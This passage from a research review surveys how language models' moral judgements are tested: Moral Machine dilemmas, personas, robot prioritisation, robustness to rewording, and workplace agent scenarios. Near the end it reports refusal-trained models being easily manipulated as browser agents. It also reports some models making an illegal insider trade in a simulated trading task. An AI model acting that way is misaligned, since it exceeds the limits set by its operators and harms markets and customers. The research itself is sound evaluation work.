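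Jin and colleagues say that the human data are descriptive and do not prescribe how a system should act. Takemoto notes that the averages come mainly from Western participants, and that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance from them means better moral judgement in practice. But the distance is easy to calculate, and reducing it has become a goal. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) presents a method for bringing a model's answers closer to those of people in a given country, and tests it on seven open models and 20 countries. The method does not use the human answers as input, but its success is still measured by how closely the model matches them, including how strongly each country favours people of high status.

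### The same dilemmas in other languages

A model that learned its moral preferences from text might answer differently in Japanese than in Spanish, and perhaps more like the people who speak each language. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, tested this with 6,500 dilemmas in the website's ten languages. The models' preferences did vary by language, but the differences didn't match the survey's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

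Vida and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters preferred to save fewer people over more, pets over humans, and people of low status over people of high status. They reported a root mean squared error of 0.672 for the model, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.0 on Takemoto's measure, because the error for nine factors is a third of the distance. Ahmad and Takemoto had put the same model's distance at 0.7, among the closest to people.

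The wording of the instructions may explain the conflict. Takemoto had asked which case was better, but Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to "choose one of the two scenarios". They suggest that this wording explains a similar reversal in GPT-3.5, though they did not test the idea. The model may have taken "choose" to mean naming the group to save, when its answer named the group to run over. A distance of 2.0 is close to what human preferences would produce with every sign reversed. If the model did misread the instruction this way, its preferences were fairly ordinary and the experiment recorded the opposite of them.

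In the same study, three small models (two called MPT and one called Falcon) chose more or less at random in every language, yet their errors of 0.32 to 0.34 were nearly as low as the best model's 0.30 and lower than GPT-3.5's. Vida and colleagues point out that these low errors don't indicate similar moral preferences.

Jin and colleagues covered many more languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each one in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To reduce refusals, they started the model's reply with an unfinished sentence that ended with the car "should save". They measured distance on six factors, leaving out legality, staying on course, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. They also used the share of decisions instead of the AMCE, so their numbers are lower than Takemoto's.

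Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. If the human shares are those that the Moral Machine's averages imply, flipping a coin would score about 0.5, so scoring below 0.6 would not be a demanding standard.

More encouragingly, most models were no further from human answers in less widely spoken languages than in widely spoken ones. For the closest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese. This is mildly surprising, because language models often perform worse in languages with little training text. However, the human data are sorted by country and the model's answers by language, and the researchers had to match the two by counting speakers, so the result doesn't show that a model has absorbed the values of a particular country such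 as Luxembourg.

### Playing a conservative, a progressive or a utilitarian

Developers and users often tell a language model to take on a persona. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 one of 14 personas, in opposing pairs such as old and young or religious and non-religious. Each model judged 10,000 dilemmas in that role.

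Political personas had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers. Its answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, measured with the same distance formula. It favoured people of high status when playing a conservative and people of low status when playing a progressive. Progressive visitors to the website, like every other group, had favoured people of high status. GPT-4o's answers as a progressive were therefore further from those of real progressives (1.16) than its answers with no persona were from those of people in general (0.85).

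Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may be tailoring its answers to what people of each political type want to hear. It could also be reproducing what progressives say they believe, which on status is closer to how the website's visitors set their sliders than to how they chose in the dilemmas. In either case, a persona's answers are a poor substitute for a survey of the people it is meant to represent.

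The results for Llama 2 are less useful because it often refused to answer. With no persona it gave a clear answer 93% of the time, but this fell to 7% when it played a conservative and 6% when it played a very religious person. The estimates of its preferences in those roles are based on the few hundred dilemmas it answered.

Extra training can have a similar effect to a persona. For *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games that had nothing to do with cars. One version learned to maximize its own payoff, and the other to weigh that payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then asked both versions questions based on the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues. Both approved of cars that save more lives, but the self-interested one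 became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, a conflict between approving and buying that people also show.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assigned models moral philosophies instead of personalities. They used 27 unusual trolley cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a collection that has gathered more than 100 million public votes. In one, diverting the trolley saves five people but destroys the Mona Lisa. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, judged every case under ten sets of instructions, for a total of 3,780 decisions.

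The models' answers varied widely with their instructions. They chose to pull the lever in 82% of cases when told to reason as utilitarians and in 31% when told to put family loyalty first. Asked whether to save a best friend instead of five strangers, they answered yes 81% of the time under family loyalty and 13% under fairness. These answers roughly follow the instructions, so they are better evidence that the models can apply a given principle than that they lack one of their own.

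With no philosophy assigned, even the best models matched the majority of human voters in only about 16 of the 27 cases (59%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well more than a fifth of the time. The human votes are also a doubtful standard, because people may not answer joke dilemmas seriously and several of the votes were nearly even. The paper is inconsistent about a case in which the person at the lever can save five people by dying. It reports public support for self-sacrifice as 38% in its table and 82% in its text. Every model chose self-sacrifice when assigned no philosophy, so it is unclear whether the models agreed with the majority in this case.

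### Robots that decide whom to help first

A language model is more likely to control a robot in a care home than to choose whom a car should hit. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) therefore changed the question from "whom to spare" to "whom to help first". They wrote nine scenarios about care, education and public services. In one, a hotel is on fire and the robot can go first to three wheelchair users or to one. In another, it chooses between a child and a grandparent who both need comfort, and in a third, between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need a rehabilitation session.

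The audit, published in June 2026, covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all of which already had successors. Each model answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The audit used four styles of instruction and 100 repetitions of each question, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

Ng and Kasneci checked only whether the robots' choices put the countries in the same order as the Moral Machine did. They did not expect the percentages to match, since being helped second is rarely fatal. Americans on the Moral Machine, for example, favoured the larger group more strongly than Japanese visitors did, so a model that follows the survey's order should favour the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. They measured the match with Kendall's *τ*, which is the number of pairs of countries in the right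 order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

Overall, *τ* was +0.086, so the models hardly followed the survey's order. Mistral Large did best, at +0.315. Telling a model which country it was in made little difference. Adding examples of what people there tend to prefer raised the overall figure to +0.319, but those examples contained part of the answer.

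Much of the low score comes from models repeating the same answer. In 52.4% of the combinations of model, scenario, instructions and country, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. A model that always picks the three wheelchair users first, in every country, produces only ties and scores zero. Ng and Kasneci consider this uniformity a risk because if many robots followed the same fixed rule, the same people could always have to wait. That worry is reasonable for a classroom, where a robot could take turns, but much less convincing for a hotel fire. People in all four countries preferred to save the larger group, and it is hard to see why a robot in Tokyo should go to the single guest first more often than a robot in Chicago.

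The results on status are more troubling. In the care scenario, GPT-4o nearly always prioritised the homeless patient over the chief executive, but when the robot was rebooking tickets after a disruption, it nearly always served a celebrity before an ordinary traveller. The order of the options could explain part of this, because the larger, younger or higher-status party was always listed first and the researchers did not repeat the test with the order reversed. Order can't explain all of it, since the homeless patient was listed second.

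The audit also has no human answers to its own scenarios. Ng and Kasneci assume that countries fall in the same order on whom a robot should help as on whom a car should spare, and acknowledge that they could not check this. A survey of people in the four countries about the nine robot scenarios would show whether the models or the order taken from the car dilemmas was wrong.

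## Tests of whether a model's moral choices are consistent and well reasoned

Takemoto, Jin and colleagues, and Ng and Kasneci all scored language models by comparing their choices with human ones. LaCroix rejects this approach, arguing that a dilemma without an agreed answer cannot measure how ethical a machine is. Other researchers have looked for tests that need no agreed answer, such as checking whether a model makes the same choice when someone rewords the question.

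### Scoring a question that has no agreed answer

LaCroix defines a benchmark as a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the score is the share of pictures that a program labels correctly, and anyone can check whether a picture shows a cat. Philosophers pick moral dilemmas because they are hard, so in LaCroix's view they have "no right answer by design", and a program's choices can't be checked in the same way. An engineer who scores a program against the Moral Machine's averages measures only how closely it matches the choices of the website's visitors.

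Someone who doubts that there are moral facts might reply that, without them, public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often measure how acceptable a choice is to the public and present the result as a measure of ethics.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Such a benchmark would require moral facts that we can know, and philosophers dispute whether any exist. Even if they do, no set of questions could cover all the rare situations a machine might meet. They would prefer researchers to talk about values and to say whose.

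The point about rare situations would also count against driving tests, which can't cover every junction but still teach examiners something about the driver. The point about moral facts is more convincing for dilemmas than for ethics in general. People who disagree about whether moral facts exist can still agree that a car should not hit a pedestrian when it could easily stop. Even some trolley cases, such as the surgeon's, have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. LaCroix's objection is therefore strongest against scoring the disputed cases.

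A defender of dilemmas can also use disputed cases, without deciding on right answers, to reveal a model's dispositions and inconsistencies. A hospital would want to know if a model always puts younger patients first, whether or not it should. And if relabeling the options makes a model switch from sparing the pedestrian to sparing the passenger, it can't have good reasons for both choices, whichever person it should spare.

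Most researchers have compared models' judgments with a reference standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethical abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 made such a comparison, and only 28 checked whether the judgments were consistent.

### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) checked how consistently language models answer Takemoto's written version of the Moral Machine. They first repeated his test of the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and got nearly identical results. When they then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", without changing the dilemmas, almost all of the model's measured preferences reversed.

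With the new labels, the model either gave no usable answer or almost always chose "(B)". A model that always picks the second option should appear to have no preferences, provided that each kind of victim is equally likely to be in either position. But Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had distributed the victims unevenly. In dilemmas about number, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 for sparing more lives, even though it ignored how many people were in danger, and one that always chose the second option would score −0.5.

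Species, age, status, fitness and gender had similar imbalances, so a habit of choosing the second option could look like a complete set of moral preferences. Such a habit explains the reversed results better than the original ones. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its usable answers, and a habit that weak would produce an AMCE of just 0.03 for number.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested several larger models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still had preferences on several factors, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. His early comparisons between models and people are therefore less reliable than they seemed.

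Oh and Demberg wrote 16 versions of each question for the large Llama model, changing the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation and other small details. When the "Case" labels were kept, an average of 16% of the answers differed from those to the original question. The model gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models they tested cannot reason morally about dilemmas.

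That conclusion is too strong for the large model. Someone tossing a coin would give 16 identical answers to only one dilemma in about 33,000. For each factor, the researchers also collected roughly 1,000 dilemmas in which the two groups differed only in that factor. They compared one answer to the original question with two answers to a reworded question, one for each set of labels, and counted the answer as flipped unless all three matched. Random guessing would produce a flip 75% of the time, because three coin tosses all match only one time in four.

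| What distinguishes the two groups | Answers that flipped when the options swapped places |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4% |
| More people or fewer | 16% |
| High or low status | 39% |
| Young or old | 73% |
| Women or men | 76% |
| Fit or unfit | 78% |

The model did no better than guessing on age, gender and fitness. Oh and Demberg treat every flip as a failure, but one would expect flips on gender from a respondent who thinks men and women count equally, because the question doesn't allow a tie and the respondent has no reason to stick with either group.

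But no moral view explains why at least half of the answers flipped for every factor, even the choice between humans and pets, when they listed Case 2 before Case 1. The model could evidently follow the task, because with the "Case" labels it chose correctly 99% of the time when one option killed people and the other spared everyone.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) later tested subtler changes. A language model rewrote ethical dilemmas by removing one unimportant sentence or changing one irrelevant detail, such as sunny weather to rain. According to the summary in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), judgments that survived small changes in wording still flipped when the story was told from a different point of view or when the researchers asked for an answer differently.

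### Do a model's choices fit a ranking?

A model can also be inconsistent across different questions. If it judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Without this property, called transitivity, the options can't be ranked from worst to least bad. Wasson, Song and colleagues argue in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) that if no ranking fits a model's choices, the model cannot have made them by weighing how wrong each option is.

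Between January and April 2026 they tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question described two moral violations in a sentence each, rather than a trolley case, and asked which was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as hurting someone physically, being disloyal or treating people unfairly, which makes 21 pairs of categories. The researchers used six groups of violations, from the most severe to the least, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all.

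A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or symbol. Wasson and colleagues told the models to answer only "1" or "2" and read off the two probabilities, so they did not need to ask each question many times. They then checked every set of 21 probabilities against three standards:

- A single ranking fits if the model gives a probability of at least 50% to the higher-ranked violation in every pair. This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
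- The ranking is decisive if all these probabilities are at least 90%. Only eight sets met this standard, and six of them came from GPT-5.2.
- A mixture of rankings fits if the model could have produced the probabilities by picking one of several rankings at random each time. This was true of 13 sets.

The first result is better than it may look, because if a coin decided all 21 pairs, the choices would fit a consistent ranking only about one time in 416. But a consistent ranking can also come from a habit unrelated to morality. If the categories always appeared in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would rank them in exactly that order.

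Reversing the order of the stories tests for such habits, and most of the models did badly. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the ranking changed or the model violated transitivity in a different way. In one comparison, physical harm went from Grok's worst violation to its second least bad. The 26 include rankings in which only two neighbouring categories swapped places, but in eight of the 30 comparisons, the model's choices fitted a ranking in one order and no ranking in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six groups of stories.

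Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets, as researchers often do. For four of the five models, the averages produced a neat ranking much like most people's, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. None of the individual sets had the same ranking as the average.

An invented example shows how averaging can create an order. Each figure is the probability that a model judges the first violation in the pair to be worse.

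| Pair | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B against C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its judgments form a cycle. In the second set, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Yet the averages rank A above B and B above C.

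Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artifact. But averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel out a habit of picking the first option, and what remains may be a weak but real preference. Still, a user who asks a question once gets one answer, and the average may not predict it well. The same caution applies to AMCEs, which average over thousands of dilemmas. The resemblance to human rankings is also weak evidence of shared values, because the stories about physical harm were more severe than those about disloyalty in every group.

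All five models answered without extended reasoning, because the researchers could not read off the probabilities once a model had started reasoning. Models that reason first might be more consistent. The researchers also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. Passing the test would not be enough to show moral competence, because a model that always judged the longer sentence to be the worse violation would have a perfectly consistent ranking.

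### The roadmap of Haas and colleagues

In 2026, Haas and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on how to test models for moral competence, which means giving acceptable answers for the right reasons. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author and philosopher Joshua May works, describes the argument. Competence matters because nobody can check in advance every decision a model might make about, for instance, who receives an organ transplant. If the model responds to the right reasons in the cases people have checked, they have better grounds to trust it in the others.

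The first of three challenges that Haas and colleagues identify is the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Its training text probably included the standard test questions and commentary on the answers. They recommend questions that the model is unlikely to have seen, designed to prevent it from succeeding by guessing what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or pick from multiple choices.

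Moral reasoning is also hard to test because many features of a situation can affect what is right. It is usually wrong to lie to one's spouse, but not if the lie keeps a surprise party secret. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test should vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's answer changes only with the relevant ones.

This test is essentially Thomson's method, used to test the respondent instead of a principle. It makes better use of trolley cases than scoring a single answer does, but someone still has to decide which details are relevant. Everyone can agree that the day of the week is irrelevant, but people disagree about whether a victim's age matters, or whether dropping a man through a trapdoor differs morally from pushing him. The test is therefore safest with details whose relevance nobody disputes.

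The remaining challenge is pluralism, since moral norms differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas's group also argues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. This makes consistency harder to judge, because a model that answers differently in Japan and Mexico could be adapting to local norms or merely reacting to the language. The examiner has to specify in advance which differences are acceptable.

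May does not think that current systems are morally competent, but says that future ones might be.

### Reading a case or remembering it

The most famous trolley cases are especially vulnerable to the facsimile problem. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of the eight models would throw the switch in the standard case, while the other declined to choose. The models also gave weight to personal force and intention, which people usually cite when they reject pushing the man off the footbridge. A model that understood the cases would probably give these answers, but so would one that only reproduced textbook discussions from its training data.

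Changing the setting of a trolley dilemma can help test whether a model's answer depends on the familiar story. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes software for giving psychological tests to language models, includes the dilemma recast as an airplane crash. If a model chose differently in the two versions, its answer about the trolley would probably depend partly on the familiar story. The same choice in both would be harder to interpret, because the model could still recognize the structure of the problem.

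Changing the facts can reveal more, provided the change makes the memorized answer wrong. In one of the joke cases that Ding and colleagues used, pulling the lever kills four people instead of five. A model that compares the numbers will pull it, but so will a model that has only memorized that people pull the lever. If the five people on the main track were already dead, diverting the trolley would kill someone and save nobody. A model that still diverted it would almost certainly not have understood the description.

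Oh and Demberg ran a test of this kind by keeping the Moral Machine's wording but letting one option spare everyone, which removed the dilemma. The large Llama model scored 99%, so it was probably not just matching the questions to a remembered answer. But choosing between some deaths and none requires very little moral judgment.

### Finding the relevant facts

Even a completely new trolley case makes it easy to identify the morally relevant facts, because its author has left out nearly everything else. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well models identify the relevant facts for themselves.

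The first experiment used 12 short moral stories from earlier research. Six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information needed. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told to look for the human one. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human ones on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's did significantly better on four.

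The second experiment used 12 new stories based on an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

Kilov and colleagues reported a coefficient, *β*, for each model. The model's chance of beating the human answer in a comparison is e^*β* / (1 + e^*β*), so a *β* of 0 means a 50% chance. The table gives these chances for identifying the relevant features and omits differences that were not statistically significant.

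| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features of the new stories. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Gemini did better than people at recognizing what further information would help.

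Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate models by doing the hardest part for them, which is picking out the relevant details. The results support this for some models, but the new stories both contained irrelevant details and could not have appeared in the models' training data, so either difference from the old stories could explain the decline. A fairer comparison would add irrelevant details to only half of the new stories.

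The human standard was also higher than "ordinary people" suggests, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than the other people. Expertise may not help with everyday moral problems, or the judges, who were not philosophers, may not have recognized it.

The models in this experiment are now several generations old, but the gap in testing that it exposed extends beyond them. Snoswell and colleagues' survey found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and had them find the moral issue in it. They describe the usual method as doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model". The figure is rhetorical, but a car or a robot must notice that someone is in danger before it can decide what to do. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models can identify when they need more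 information.

Almost half of the papers asked models to justify their judgments, but none investigated whether the models had actually made the judgments for those reasons. This is a serious gap, since a model can write a good argument for a choice it based on a label.

Snoswell and colleagues would look for four marks of a reasonable agent rather than for right answers. Its judgments fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Somebody would have to set the limits of the range, but that is easier than choosing one correct answer. The range would surely include both of Thomson's views about the bystander and exclude killing the patient for his organs.

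Chiu and colleagues (2026) have started to score the reasoning itself in *MoReBench*. They found that neither the usual scaling laws nor a model's scores in mathematics, coding and science predict how well it reasons about moral problems. Takemoto's scaling law for agreement with the public is therefore weak evidence that larger models reason better.

### From answers to actions

A model that reasons well in conversation might still act badly when it controls something. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which the values that models reported did not predict their later judgments, and Snoswell and colleagues write that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict its behaviour. Their evidence includes a 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate when operating a web browser. That finding is better evidence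 about how well models resist manipulation than about how they act in dilemmas. A direct test would give a model the same dilemma once as a question and once as a task. Bostyn and colleagues made this comparison in their study with mice, using a different group of students for each version.

Libert and colleagues tested the action half of this comparison. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a role in a simulated workplace and recorded a single decision:

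- An agent monitoring an industrial site can act to stop a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
- An agent at a financial company can tell a customer how the company uses personal data, or just send a link to its privacy policy.

The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words, and raised the stakes in five steps, for example by making the leak more dangerous. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In further runs, they added information that settled the matter, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak.

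The test checks whether a model behaves the same way in all five wordings, moves in only one direction as the stakes rise, and avoids choosing almost at random. It also checks whether the model chooses the option favoured by everyone affected and everyone in authority when they all agree. Apart from this last requirement, the test doesn't depend on which choice is right. In the scenario about personal data, Claude nearly always answered the customer's question, while another model, Kimi K2.6, usually just sent the link, yet their overall scores were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1. This illustrates the reply to LaCroix, because the test can find faults even when there is disagreement about the right choice.

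It found that no model met all four requirements in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.4. Each version was run 100 times, so chance cannot explain differences of that size.

However, these are each model's worst results, and some of them could be less alarming than they sound. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it was cheapest and in 2% when it was most expensive, so it was clearly responding to the price. Near the price at which a model switches its recommendation, a slight difference in emphasis could change the result of almost every run, and it can sway a person close to a decision just as easily.

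A high score doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Several models scored almost perfectly in the chemical scenario by following the engineer's request no matter how serious the leak was, and changing course only when the added information settled the matter. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to raise their scores might make them rigid. Claude showed this kind of rigidity in the data scenario, where it kept giving the customer details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

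A model's behavior can also depend on how its operator configures it. Libert and colleagues gave seven models an existing scenario that tempts a trading agent to use inside information, and varied the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to make the illegal trade at every temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53% at 0.6.
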